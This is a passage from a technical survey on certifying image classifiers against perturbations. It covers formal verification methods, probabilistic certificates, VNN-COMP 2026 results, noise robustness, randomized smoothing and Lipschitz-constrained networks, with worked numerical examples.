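To check all θ at once, a verifier needs a description of the set of images those θ produce. A box is the easy description, but it also covers many images that the transformation never produces. In *Formal Verification of CNN-based Perception Systems*, Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2018) avoid the box by placing the transformation in front of the network as extra layers. The enlarged network then takes θ as its input, and the image becomes part of the weights.

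Contrast and brightness show how this works. If μ is the contrast factor and ν the brightness shift, then each pixel becomes

x′(p) = μ · x(p) + ν.

For a fixed image, each pixel's original value x(p) is a constant, so μx(p) + ν is a linear layer with two inputs, μ and ν, and one output per pixel. The weight on μ is x(p), and the weight on ν is 1. For an MNIST digit, the verifier therefore has to cover a two-dimensional rectangle instead of the 784-dimensional box it would need if every pixel could vary independently. Clipping a value v to the range from 0 to 1 can also be written as part of the network, because it equals ReLU(v) − ReLU(v − 1), where ReLU(z) is the larger of z and 0. Verifiers already handle ReLU because it is the most common non-linear step in image classifiers.

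This lets the verifier track how the pixel values change together. Suppose two pixels have the values 0.2 and 0.6, and the brightness shift lies between −0.1 and 0.1. The second pixel is always 0.4 brighter than the first. With a box, the verifier has only the separate ranges, 0.1 to 0.3 and 0.5 to 0.7, so it must allow for any difference between 0.2 and 0.6.

Kouvaros and Lomuscio also treat shifts and scaling. These are harder because θ determines which part of the original image each pixel comes from, and the new pixel values are generally not linear in θ. A proof therefore needs bounds on the interpolation between pixels.

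Kouvaros and Lomuscio also dismiss an unpublished framework, apparently VeriVis, as a heuristic search that is not guaranteed to find every misclassification. This looks mistaken for digital images, since testing one angle from each interval covers all the others in it. However, the two methods cover different sets of images, because VeriVis checks those with whole-number pixel values, while Kouvaros and Lomuscio let θ vary continuously and do not round the result.

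### Bounding the margin

Bound propagation starts from the range of the input and calculates guaranteed limits for each layer in turn, ending with the margin. A toy network with one input, the brightness shift b, is enough to show the main ideas. Let its margin be

m(b) = ReLU(0.5 + 2b) − ReLU(0.3 + b),

where the first term is the score of the correct class and the second is the score of its only rival.

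The simplest method gives each quantity its own interval. For shifts b of up to 0.1 in either direction, the first term lies between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second between 0.2 and 0.4. The smallest difference these intervals allow is 0.3 − 0.4, so the method proves only that m ≥ −0.1, which isn't enough for a certificate. But this worst case can never occur, because the first term is 0.3 only when b = −0.1 and the second is 0.4 only when b = 0.1.

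Linear bound propagation avoids this loss by writing each limit as a formula in b. Over this range both ReLU inputs stay positive, so each ReLU passes its input through unchanged. The margin is then exactly (0.5 + 2b) − (0.3 + b) = 0.2 + b, which is at least 0.1, so the property holds.

For shifts of up to 0.4, each ReLU input can be positive or negative, and the margin is no longer a single straight line. The verifier then encloses each ReLU between two lines. If the input z runs from l (negative) to u (positive), then

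αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

for any α between 0 and 1. The lower line for the first term, minus the upper line for the second, gives a lower limit on the margin. With α = 1 this limit is 0.15 + 1.125b, which falls to −0.3 at b = −0.4. With α = 0.4375, the terms in b cancel, and the limit is about −0.13 throughout. α-CROWN, one of the methods inside α,β-CROWN, searches for good values of α automatically. In this example, however, no choice of α gives a positive limit, and a negative limit leaves the question open. The classifier may fail, or the lines may simply be too loose.

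To determine whether a classifier is stable over a range of perturbations, the verifier splits the range at the points where a ReLU switches on or off. The margin is exactly linear within each piece.

| Range of b | ReLU(0.5 + 2b) | ReLU(0.3 + b) | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 to −0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 (a tie) |
| −0.3 to −0.25 | 0 | 0.3 + b | −0.3 − b, between −0.05 and 0 |
| −0.25 to 0.4 | 0.5 + 2b | 0.3 + b | 0.2 + b, between −0.05 and 0.6 |

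The margin is positive only for b above −0.2. Between −0.3 and −0.2 the rival class scores higher, with the largest gap at b = −0.25, and at −0.3 or below the two scores are equal. The classifier can therefore be certified for any range that stays above −0.2, but b = −0.25 is a counterexample for the range up to 0.4.

Branch-and-bound repeats this procedure on real networks. The verifier computes a lower bound on the margin over the whole set and stops if it is positive. Otherwise it splits the set in two, bounds each half, discards any half it proves stable, and splits the rest again. Some verifiers split the range of the input, which works well when θ is only one or two numbers. For images with thousands of free values, it is usually better to split on whether a ReLU is on or off. A ReLU network has finitely many on/off patterns, so with exact arithmetic the procedure must finish. This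 can take a very long time, because 50 undecided ReLUs allow about 10¹⁵ patterns, although good bounds eliminate most of them in large groups.

Mixed-integer programming, the method that Kouvaros and Lomuscio use, leaves the search to a general-purpose optimiser. For each undecided ReLU, with input z and output r, it introduces a variable a that must be 0 or 1, and four constraints:

r ≥ 0, r ≥ z, r ≤ u·a, r ≤ z − l(1 − a).

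If a = 1, these constraints force r = z, and if a = 0, they force r = 0. They are all linear once a is fixed. The optimiser then minimises the margin, and in the toy example it would return exactly −0.05. α,β-CROWN uses this formulation only for smaller networks.

### Guarantees for random perturbations

When neither enumeration nor bounding finishes in time, a tester can draw perturbations at random and count the failures. The tester first chooses a distribution over θ, such as angles spread evenly between −10 and 10 degrees. Let q be the probability that a draw from this distribution makes the classifier fail on the image. The chance of no failures in n independent draws is (1 − q)ⁿ. For n = 1,000, this is below 5% if q exceeds about 0.3%. A tester who sees no failures in 1,000 draws can therefore state, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is at most 0.3%.

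*PRoA* (Zhang, Ruan and Fieldsend, 2022) turns this idea into a general procedure that works with any perturbation one can sample. Let d be half the gap between the two highest class probabilities that the network assigns to the original image. If every class's probability changes by less than d, the top class stays the same, because a fall in its probability and a rise in the second class's would together be smaller than the gap. PRoA estimates how often the changes stay below d.

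This criterion is conservative. Suppose the original probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so d = 0.15. If a slight rotation changes them to 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, the network becomes more confident in the same class, but PRoA counts the draw as a failure because one probability moved by 0.3, more than d. Counting changed labels directly would give a better result here.

Turning the estimate into a guarantee requires a concentration bound, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true value. With n draws, Hoeffding's inequality puts the error at no more than √(ln(2/δ)/2n) with confidence 1 − δ. For 1,000 draws and 95% confidence, that is 4.3 percentage points, much worse than the 0.3% above. The inequality holds for averages of any quantity between 0 and 1 and does not use the fact that the observed failure rate is zero.

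Hoeffding's inequality also requires the tester to fix the number of draws in advance. Someone who keeps sampling until the estimate looks good will too often stop when it looks good by chance. PRoA therefore uses an adaptive version of the inequality, which remains valid no matter when the tester stops. With the constants that Zhang and colleagues recommend, the margin of error after 1,000 draws is between 7 and 8 percentage points. In return, the procedure can stop early on easy images and spend more draws on difficult ones.

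Pautov, Tursynbek and colleagues (2021), in *CC-Cert*, use the same half-gap d but also take into account how large each change is. If Z is the largest change in any class's probability, the Chernoff–Cramér inequality gives, for every t > 0,

P(Z ≥ d) ≤ E[e^(tZ)] / e^(td),

where E is the average over the chosen distribution. CC-Cert estimates this average from 200 draws and picks the t that gives the lowest bound. It does this 30 times, takes the highest of the 30 results and divides it by 0.9, so that one lucky sample cannot make the bound too low.

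This safeguard assumes that the standard deviation of e^(tZ) is about the same as its mean. If so, the chance that the final bound is too low is at most (1/3)³⁰, which is negligible. But rare, severe failures break the assumption. For example, a network's output might stay constant except at one rotation in 10,000, where the prediction flips. There is about a 55% chance that all 6,000 draws miss the flip. The calculated bound then shrinks to practically zero as t grows, although the true failure rate is 0.01%. Counting failures needs no such assumption and would give an upper limit of 0.05% on the failure rate from the same 6,000 draws.

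Pautov and colleagues report the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and whose bound is below a chosen threshold. This "probabilistically certified accuracy" is not a lower bound on worst-case accuracy, because it includes images on which rare failures remain. It can be higher than the accuracy under attack, which is impossible for an ordinary certified accuracy.

The confidence level also applies to each image separately. If a tester issues certificates for 10,000 images at 95% confidence each, up to about 500 could be wrong on average. To be 95% confident that all 10,000 hold at the same 0.3% failure limit, the tester needs about 4,100 clean draws per image, compared with 1,000 when certifying a single image.

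A probabilistic certificate is weaker than a worst-case proof because an adversary doesn't draw at random. If the classifier fails only between 9.98 and 10 degrees, a random angle between −10 and 10 causes a failure about once in 1,000 draws, but an adversary can choose 9.99 every time. The certificate also depends on the assumed distribution of angles. A 0.3% limit on the failure rate for evenly spread angles may not hold for a camera that is usually tilted 9 or 10 degrees.

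If the perturbation does arise by chance, though, the probabilistic statement can be more useful. A worst-case verifier reports an image as not robust whether the classifier fails at a single angle or at half of all angles. Zhang and colleagues compare the situation to a wireless link, where engineers accept an occasional lost message if the rate is low enough. For a camera that takes 30 pictures a second, a failure rate of 0.3% would mean one error about every 11 seconds. A system that combines many frames might tolerate this, but the certificate assumes independent draws, and errors caused by vibration tend to come in runs.

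Randomized smoothing also uses sampling, but it replaces the original classifier with a vote over that classifier's predictions on noisy copies of the input. Its certificate covers every perturbation within a norm ball, at a stated confidence level.

### What verifiers could prove in 2026

VNN-COMP, an annual competition, is the best current measure of what verifiers can do. Its organisers run every tool on rented computers of equal cost, with a time limit for each case. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, and a wrong answer loses 150. In July 2026 α,β-CROWN won the main track with 2,344 points out of 2,400. Vibecheck was second with 2,279, and PyRAT third with 1,814. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months, using the AI coding tool Claude Code to write it.

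The competition also covers aircraft controllers, power grids and other applications. The table gives the results of the two leading tools on the main image-classification benchmarks.

| Images and type of network | Perturbation | Parameters | Cases | α,β-CROWN: proved + refuted | α,β-CROWN: solved | Vibecheck: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, residual | ℓ∞ | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 + 33 | 80.0% | 79.0% |
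| TinyImageNet, residual | ℓ∞ | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 + 38 | 88.5% | 89.0% |
| CIFAR-10, vision transformer | ℓ∞, 1/255 | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 + 0 | 61.5% | 55.5% |
| CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, trained for certification | ℓ∞, 1/255 to 8/255 | – | 60 | 27 + 11 | 63.3% | 55.0% |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | one pixel up to all pixels | 138 million | 18 | 18 + 0 | 100% | 88.9% |
| Digits and CIFAR-10, fully connected | set around each image | 0.6–1.1 million | 180 | 25 + 127 | 84.4% | 84.4% |
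| Traffic signs, binary weights | ℓ∞, 1 to 15 levels | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 + 36 | 80.0% | 48.9% |
| Indoor objects, convolutional | camera movement | 0.5–7.4 million | 100 | 93 + 6 | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| MNIST with generated shear | shear | 0.3–0.9 million | 72 | 64 + 8 | 100% | 100% |

These percentages count refutations as well as proofs, so they are not certified accuracies. On traffic signs, α,β-CROWN solved 80% of the cases without proving any image robust. The designers also choose the cases for their difficulty. For CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, they removed the images that CROWN, a basic form of linear bound propagation, could already prove. In the set trained for certification, α,β-CROWN had failed to solve 30% of the cases in an earlier run of 1,000 seconds.

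The number of parameters is not a good guide to difficulty either. α,β-CROWN solved all 18 cases for VGG-16, which has 138 million parameters, but only 61.5% of those for transformers with fewer than 80,000. Some of the VGG-16 cases change only one pixel, which leaves most of the network's first layer unchanged. Transformers also multiply uncertain quantities together, and linear bounds are looser for a product than for a ReLU.

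Most of the perturbations are ℓ∞ balls, and none of the benchmarks in the table tests colour changes. The camera benchmark is geometric, but its movements are tiny, such as 0.01 millimetres or 0.00025 degrees. Its designers recorded the lowest and highest value of each pixel during the movement and gave the verifiers the resulting box. Solving 99% of these cases is therefore little evidence about the tilts a real camera mount allows. The shear benchmark resembles the method of Kouvaros and Lomuscio, with a generative network in front of the classifier. A proof covers every image this network produces from the stated inputs, but the network only approximates real shear.

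Several tools also gave wrong answers. Ladner and colleagues count 955 penalties for Agate, 94 for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum and one for α,β-CROWN. These counts include missing or invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs, so they overstate how often the tools gave false proofs. Agate's developer blames a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. The single penalty for α,β-CROWN came from SoundnessBench, a set of artificial cases with hidden counterexamples that ordinary attacks tend to miss. Vibecheck and PyRAT had no penalties.

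But a record without penalties is weak evidence that a tool is sound, because the organisers can detect a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. SobolBox searches for failures by sampling and reports a proof when the sampled outputs stay within safe limits. Its developer calls these results "high-confidence but unsound". It reported 204 such "proofs" in the main track and received only two penalties in total.

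The vision-transformer benchmark has the same weakness. Its designers removed most images with known counterexamples, and they warn that it may not reveal unsound verifiers. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 cases, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN, and Ladner and colleagues do not explain the difference. ACT solved only 24.5% of the CIFAR-100 cases and received seven penalties on the shear benchmark. Until someone checks ACT's proofs independently, α,β-CROWN's 61.5% is the safer estimate of the share of transformer cases that can be proved.

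Rounding errors can also invalidate a proof. Most proofs assume exact arithmetic, but the network runs with numbers of limited precision, so a very small positive margin in the proof can be negative when the network runs. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples slightly outside the permitted input range, so a proof and a counterexample for the same case could both count as correct. In 2026, the organisers required the input to satisfy the limits exactly and ran the network themselves. If the output missed the condition for a counterexample by no more than 0.0001, the tool still received full points, but the organisers did not use the result to penalise other tools. They eventually want to require verifiers to output the proof itself, so that a separate program can check it.

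## How do classifiers cope with noise, and what can be certified?

A classifier that tolerates large random noise may fail on a much smaller perturbation chosen by an adversary. Even so, adding random noise is one of the main ways to certify a classifier against adversarial perturbations.

### Four kinds of random noise

Gaussian and uniform noise add a random number to each pixel value. Shot noise occurs because photons reach the sensor at random, so two equally bright pixels collect slightly different numbers of them. If a white pixel collects λ photons on average, a pixel of brightness v collects N photons, where N has mean λv and follows a Poisson distribution, the standard one for counts of independent events. The sensor then records N/λ as the pixel's value.

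| Noise | New value of a pixel with value v (0 to 1) | Magnitude | Setting with a typical change of 0.1 at mid-grey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | v plus a bell-curve draw with standard deviation σ | σ | σ = 0.1 |
| Uniform | v plus a draw spread evenly from −w to w | w | w = 0.17 |
| Shot | N/λ, where N is a Poisson count with mean λv | λ (smaller is stronger) | λ = 50 |
| Impulse (salt-and-pepper) | 0 or 1 with probability p, otherwise v | p | p = 4% |

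At the settings in the last column, a mid-grey pixel (v = 0.5) has the same root-mean-square change under each type of noise, so the perturbations have about the same ℓ2 length. Gaussian noise changes almost every pixel a little, while impulse noise changes one pixel in 25 by 0.5. Shot noise depends on the pixel's brightness, because its standard deviation is √(v/λ). At λ = 50, a black pixel gets no noise and a white one gets noise with a standard deviation of about 0.14.

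### People and networks under noise

In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) compared how well people and three standard networks of the time, ResNet-152, VGG-19 and GoogLeNet, sorted photographs into 16 everyday categories. For the noise test, they converted the pictures to greyscale, cut the contrast to 30% and added uniform noise at eight levels, from w = 0 to w = 0.9. Five people each classified 1,280 pictures and saw each one for 200 milliseconds.

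Low contrast made this test harder than it would have been with the same noise on full-contrast pictures. All pixel values were squeezed into the range from 0.35 to 0.65, and stretching the picture back to full contrast would multiply the noise by 3.3. A width of w = 0.1 is therefore equivalent to 0.33 on a full-contrast picture. However, the low contrast also prevented clipping up to w = 0.35. Clipping affected 17.2% of pixels at w = 0.6 and 44.4% at w = 0.9, so the last two points of the curve show a smaller effect than unclipped noise would have.

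All three networks lost accuracy faster than people as the noise grew, and their errors were skewed towards certain categories. ResNet-152 called almost every very noisy picture a bottle, whereas people kept using all 16 categories about equally often.

Training on noise removed this weakness, but only for the type of noise in the training set. Geirhos and colleagues trained a smaller network, ResNet-50, on pictures with uniform noise. It then beat people on uniform noise but was close to chance on salt-and-pepper noise. A network trained on salt-and-pepper noise likewise failed on uniform noise, although the two look much alike to a person. Even networks trained on every distortion in the experiment except one of these two noises scored only 11% to 14% on the missing one, where chance was 6.25% and a network trained on that noise scored above 70%. A single score for "noise" can therefore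 hide near-chance accuracy on one type.

The gap between people and models has narrowed since then. In the 2024 tests by Shen and colleagues, people outperformed the best models only at lower levels of Gaussian noise.

### Why random noise does so little harm

Suppose the boundary between the correct class and its rival is flat, and the image lies at a distance D from it. Gaussian noise moves the image in all d dimensions at once, but only the movement at right angles to the boundary can change the prediction. That movement is a single bell-curve draw with standard deviation σ. The chance of an error is therefore

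P(error) = Φ(−D/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve falls below z.

The length of the noise grows with the number of dimensions d, although d does not appear in this formula. The length is about σ√d, or 5.5 for σ = 0.1 on a 32×32 colour image. If the boundary is 0.3 away, this noise causes an error only 0.13% of the time, but an adversary who heads straight for the boundary needs a perturbation one-eighteenth as long as the noise.

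The pattern also holds for real networks, whose boundaries are curved. Fawzi and colleagues report that the average perturbation needed to fool two ImageNet networks, CaffeNet and GoogLeNet, had one hundredth the ℓ2 length of a typical image. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) extend the theory to other distributions, including noise drawn uniformly from a norm ball, in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*. They find that their bounds accurately predict the robustness of deep networks.

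When noise is limited separately for each value, the gap between worst-case and random changes also depends on how many values the classifier relies on. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. If an adversary may change each value by up to w, the worst change to the score is w times the sum of the absolute weights. If each value instead receives independent uniform noise between −w and w, the standard deviation of the change is w/√3 times the square root of the sum of the squared weights. With 3,072 equal weights, the worst change is 96 times this standard deviation. If all the weight is on a single value, the factor is only √3, or about 1.7.

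The formula for the error rate can also be used to estimate the distance to the boundary. If the boundary is flat, a classifier that errs on 1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.1 has a boundary about 0.23 away. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) use this kind of reasoning in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* to argue that adversarial examples and errors under random noise are two forms of the same phenomenon.

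The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality supports part of this without assuming a flat boundary. If the region where the classifier errs contains 1% of the noisy copies, then at least half of the copies lie within 0.23 of that region, whatever its shape. However, the inequality applies to the noisy copies, not to the clean image at their centre. If the boundary were a sphere around the clean image, the distance from that image to the nearest error could be almost the length of the noise vector.

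This relation also implies that an ordinary noise test can reveal little about the worst case. To move a flat boundary from a distance of 0.23 to 0.5, a developer would have to reduce the error rate at σ = 0.1 from 1% to about one in 3.5 million. A magnitude sweep on 10,000 images would be too small to distinguish that rate from zero.

### Randomized smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, turn the link between noise and distance into a proof. They start from any classifier f and define a new one, g, which takes a vote. It adds Gaussian noise ε to the image many times, runs f on each noisy copy and returns the most frequent answer:

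g(x) = the class c with the highest probability P[f(x + ε) = c].

Let A be the winning class and p its share of the vote, and assume p is above one half. If an adversary adds a perturbation δ to the image, the distribution of noisy copies shifts by δ. The new distribution still overlaps the old one, which limits how many votes A can lose.

To find the largest possible loss, compare how likely each noisy picture z is in the two clouds. The likelihood in the shifted cloud, divided by the likelihood in the original one, is

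exp( δ·(z − x)/σ² − ‖δ‖²/2σ² ),

where ‖δ‖ is the ℓ2 length of δ. This ratio depends only on how far z lies in the direction of δ. Pictures far along that direction become more common after the shift, and pictures on the opposite side become rarer. The worst possible f therefore answers A on the pictures furthest back, enough of them to make up the share p, and something else on all the others. A standard result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, guarantees that no other f with the same p loses more votes.

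This worst-case f has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, at a distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from the image. (Φ⁻¹ reverses Φ, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33.) After the shift, A keeps at least the share

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ ).

A still wins if this is above one half, which is true whenever ‖δ‖ is smaller than the certified radius

R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, R is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a 32×32 colour image, a change of this length alters each value by about 0.021, or 5 levels out of 255. The same length is enough to take one colour value of one pixel from zero to full brightness, but not to turn a whole pixel from black to white, which takes √3, or about 1.73.

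The proof uses only f's votes, so it works for a network of any size or design, even one available only through an online service. For the same reason, it does not show whether the votes are correct. A network like the ResNet-152 in the 2018 experiment, which labels nearly every noisy picture "bottle", would have a large certified radius for that label. Developers therefore train f on noisy images or put a denoiser in front of it.

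The certificate also applies only to the vote. An adversarial example for f may lie well inside the radius, so an operator who certifies g but runs f once on each image to save time has no guarantee.

### Samples, abstentions and the choice of σ

Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so the tester estimates it. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) uses 2,000 noisy copies of each image in its standard set-up. The tester uses the first 50 to pick the winning class, then counts the votes for that class among the other 1,950 and uses the count to calculate a lower confidence limit on p. Reusing the first 50 would bias the estimate upwards, because the class won partly by luck in those draws.

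Using the lower confidence limit instead of the observed share reduces the certified radius. If the classifier assigns 1,930 of 1,950 copies to the top class, the observed share is 99%, but the lower limit at 99.9% confidence is about 98%. With σ = 0.5, the radius falls from 1.16 to about 1.03. If the lower limit is one half or less, the procedure gives no certified answer.

A finite sample can never show that p equals 1, so even a unanimous vote can certify only a limited radius. At 99.9% confidence and σ = 0.5, a unanimous vote of 1,950 copies certifies a radius of 1.35. With 10,000 copies the limit is 1.60, and with 100,000 it is 1.91. Fifty times the computation adds about 40% to the largest possible radius.

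For a given p, a larger σ gives a larger radius, but it also hides more of the image, which lowers p. Suppose the winning class gets 99.9% of the votes at σ = 0.25, 95% at σ = 0.5 and 70% at σ = 1. The radii are then 0.77, 0.82 and 0.52, so σ = 0.5 is the best of the three for this image. An image that loses its details at lower noise levels would get a larger radius from a smaller σ, but testers normally fix one σ for the whole data set.

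The noise also lowers accuracy on clean photographs. At radius zero, with σ = 0.5, the smoothed ResNet-50 that Zargarbashi and colleagues tested was certifiably correct on 60% of ImageNet photographs and abstained on 21%. An ordinary ResNet-50 gets about 76% of clean photographs right.

Zargarbashi and colleagues also tested a newer combination, in which a diffusion model removes the noise and a large vision transformer classifies the result. It abstained on only 8% of the pictures, but its certified accuracy at radius zero was about the same, at 59%, so it certified a wrong answer on about 32% of all the pictures.

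### Networks with limited sensitivity

Smoothing needs thousands of runs because it treats the network as a black box. The alternative is to build a network whose sensitivity has a known limit. A network F is L-Lipschitz if moving the image by a distance r moves its list of class scores by at most L·r. The gap between two scores can then shrink by at most √2·L·r, where the factor √2 allows for one score falling while the other rises. If the top score leads the next by m, the prediction cannot change within the radius

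R = m/(√2·L).

A single run of the network gives both the prediction and the certificate. With L = 1 and a lead of 0.3, R is about 0.21.

A large lead doesn't show that a classifier is robust unless L is known. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a review of ten years of such networks, compares two classifiers on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 led by 10.2 but lost that lead within a distance of about 0.07. A network with L = 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24.

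Every network made of standard layers other than attention has a finite L, and the easy way to calculate it is to multiply the limits of all the layers. But if each of fifty layers can amplify a change 1.5 times, the product is about 600 million, which makes the certified radius useless. Designers therefore give every layer a limit of 1. They mostly use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length, so the signal neither grows nor fades as it passes through the network.

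Training normally destroys orthogonality, because each update changes the matrices. Brau and colleagues group the remedies by where they act. A penalty during training pulls each matrix towards an orthogonal one, but never makes it exactly orthogonal. A formula inside the network can turn any matrix into an orthogonal one, but it must be computed throughout training. The training algorithm can instead take only steps that lead from one orthogonal matrix to another.

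*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) restricts the training steps in this way. The exact step requires a matrix exponential, which takes a lot of computation, but the steps in large networks are so small that the first few terms of a series are nearly exact. After each pass through the training data, the program replaces every matrix with the nearest orthogonal one to remove the accumulated error. The network also needs to combine information from neighbouring pixels, which is usually done with a convolution. Hu and colleagues prove that, if the picture wraps round at the edges, a convolution on a single channel preserves length only if it does no more than shift the picture and perhaps flip its sign. Their network therefore shifts some channels by one pixel and uses orthogonal matrices to mix them with the rest. These methods made it practical to train networks with up to 2 billion parameters.

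Randomized smoothing fits the same framework, except that its Lipschitz bound comes from averaging over noise instead of from the network's layers. Brau and colleagues point out that Φ⁻¹ of the vote share is a (1/σ)-Lipschitz function of the image, whatever f is. For σ = 0.5 and a vote share of p = 0.99, this value starts at 2.33 and can fall by at most 2 per unit of distance, so the image must move at least 1.16 before the value reaches zero, where the vote share is one half. This is the radius from the earlier proof.

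Certifying a network by limiting its sensitivity is difficult with transformers. Their attention layers multiply parts of the input together, so their sensitivity has no upper limit. Modified versions exist, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified this way at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

Software errors can also make certificates wrong. Some programs estimate a layer's limit with a method that approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early gives too small an L and too large a radius. Brau and colleagues describe flaws in the reference code for GloRo, a well-known method. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of MNIST digits at a radius of 1.58, although more adversarial examples existed within that distance than the certificates allowed. They also warn that LipNeXt trains with low-precision numbers, so its guarantee depends on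 the arithmetic of the whole procedure.

### Certified accuracy in 2026

The table compares LipNeXt's results from January 2026 with Zargarbashi and colleagues' smoothing results from the same year. All radii are ℓ2 distances on the 0-to-1 scale. The smoothing rows use σ = 0.5, and their accuracy at radius zero leaves out abstentions.

| Data and method | Accuracy at radius 0 | Certified accuracy | Runs per image |
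|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, LipNeXt, 256 million parameters | 85.0% | 73.2% at 0.14, 58.8% at 0.28, 43.3% at 0.42 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10, LipNeXt, 512 million, extra generated images | 92.7% | 81.7% at 0.14, 68.6% at 0.28, 55.8% at 0.42 | 1 |
| ImageNet, LipNeXt, 2 billion, trained for small radii | 57.0% | 41.2% at 0.14 | 1 |
| ImageNet, LipNeXt, 2 billion, trained for large radii | 41.0% | 22.4% at 1 | 1 |
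| ImageNet, smoothed ResNet-50 | 60.0% | 56.1% at 0.14, 47.6% at 0.5, 41.1% at 0.75 | 2,000 |
| ImageNet, smoothed denoiser and transformer | 59.4% | 55.2% at 0.25, 51.6% at 0.5, 48.2% at 0.75 | 10,000 |

On ImageNet, at a radius of 0.14, the smoothed ResNet-50 leads the best LipNeXt by about 15 points. But smoothing needs 2,000 runs per image, and its guarantee depends on the sample, with a small chance of error for each image.

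LipNeXt involves the same trade-off as choosing σ. Hu and colleagues trained separate networks for the two ImageNet radii, and the one for radius 1 loses 16 points of clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10 without extra data, AOL, an older design, still has the best certified accuracy at radius 0.42 (49.0%), but its clean accuracy is only 71.6%.

Hu and colleagues present their ImageNet results as evidence that these networks benefit from scale, and their scaling tests support this. On 400 of the ImageNet classes, certified accuracy at radius 1 rose from 22.9% to 30.0% as they widened a 32-layer network from 1,024 to 4,096 channels. Extra depth helped less, and going from 64 to 128 layers brought no gain. The advantage over earlier work is harder to judge. At radius 1, LipNeXt leads by 8 points, but the network it is compared with has only 51 million parameters. At radius 0.14, LipNeXt with 2 billion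 parameters and no extra images leads an earlier network, BRONet, by only half a point. BRONet reached 40.7% with 86 million parameters and extra generated images.

In the 2026 verification competition, α,β-CROWN proved a certified accuracy of 66.0% for a CIFAR-10 network under ℓ∞ changes of up to 2 levels out of 255. An ℓ2 certificate also covers an ℓ∞ ball whose radius is the ℓ2 radius divided by √d. On CIFAR-10, LipNeXt's largest ℓ2 radius, 0.42, therefore covers ℓ∞ changes of up to 1.95 levels, with a certified accuracy of at least 55.8%. Training and verifying for the ℓ∞ ball directly thus gives about 10 points more, even at a slightly larger magnitude. But the ℓ2 certificate also covers changes outside its ℓ∞ ball, such as a change of 100 levels to a single value.

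On ImageNet, the same conversion gives almost no ℓ∞ guarantee. A 224×224 colour image has 150,528 values, so an ℓ2 radius of 1 covers ℓ∞ changes of only two-thirds of a level. Digital images use whole-number levels, so the only image in that range is the original. Covering a one-level change to every value requires an ℓ2 radius of 1.52, which is larger than any in the table.

### Cheaper certificates that are right on average

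Zargarbashi and colleagues propose a certificate, ProxC, that avoids most of the sampling but gives a weaker guarantee. Before deployment, they run the full smoothing certificate on a few hundred unlabelled calibration images, then look for a quick test that rarely approves images the full certificate rejects. In their experiments, the test adds noise to the image once, runs the network and approves the prediction if the network's confidence in it exceeds a threshold. They choose the lowest threshold that keeps false approvals rare enough on the calibration images.

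The guarantee must still hold after an adversary has altered the image, so the method is calibrated to a lower failure rate than the one it guarantees. For a guaranteed limit of 5% at radius r, the target is Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − r/σ), the same formula that bounds the vote in smoothing. With σ = 0.5, the target is 2.7% at a radius of 0.14, 0.4% at 0.5 and 0.08% at 0.75. A calibration set of 500 images cannot demonstrate a rate as low as 0.08%, because the method always counts one extra failure, which makes 1/501, or about 0.2%, the lowest rate it can show. This would explain why the standard version has no result at 0.75. A variant that uses 20,000 noisy copies of each calibration image does give a result at that radius.

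For ResNet-50 on ImageNet at a radius of 0.14, ProxC approved a correct prediction on 48.5% of the images, compared with 56.1% for full smoothing. At a radius of 0.5, the rates were 28.0% and 47.6%. ProxC needs 51 runs per image instead of 2,000: 50 to choose the label by vote and one to approve it. An operator can also run the full certificate on the images ProxC rejects. At 0.14 this recovers the approvals ProxC misses, but takes 829 runs per image on average.

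In return, the operator gives up any guarantee about an individual image. ProxC guarantees only that, on average, at most 5% of future images will be approved even though an adversary has changed their prediction. The measured rate at 0.14 was 2.3% of all images. Because only 56% of images were approved, about 4% of approvals were false. If the rate reached the 5% limit, about 9% of approvals would be false.

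False approvals can also be much more common in some classes than the average suggests, and the average holds only while new images resemble the calibration set. Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest uses such as auditing large data sets, where occasional false approvals do little harm. The guarantee is poorly suited to systems where attackers can choose which images to submit, because they can submit only the kinds on which the quick test is least reliable.

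## What happens when only a few pixels change?

The magnitude k of a pixel change is the number of pixels altered, and each can take any permitted value. The images that differ from the original in at most k pixels form an ℓ0 ball. In some papers, each of a colour pixel's three values counts as a separate change, but here a pixel counts once, however many of its values change.

When only a few pixels change, random changes cause far fewer errors than worst-case ones. Suppose only one pixel in a 32×32 picture can change the prediction, and half of its possible colours do so. A random one-pixel change then causes an error about once in 2,000 tries, so average-case accuracy on this picture is 99.95%, but an adversary who finds the pixel can cause an error every time.

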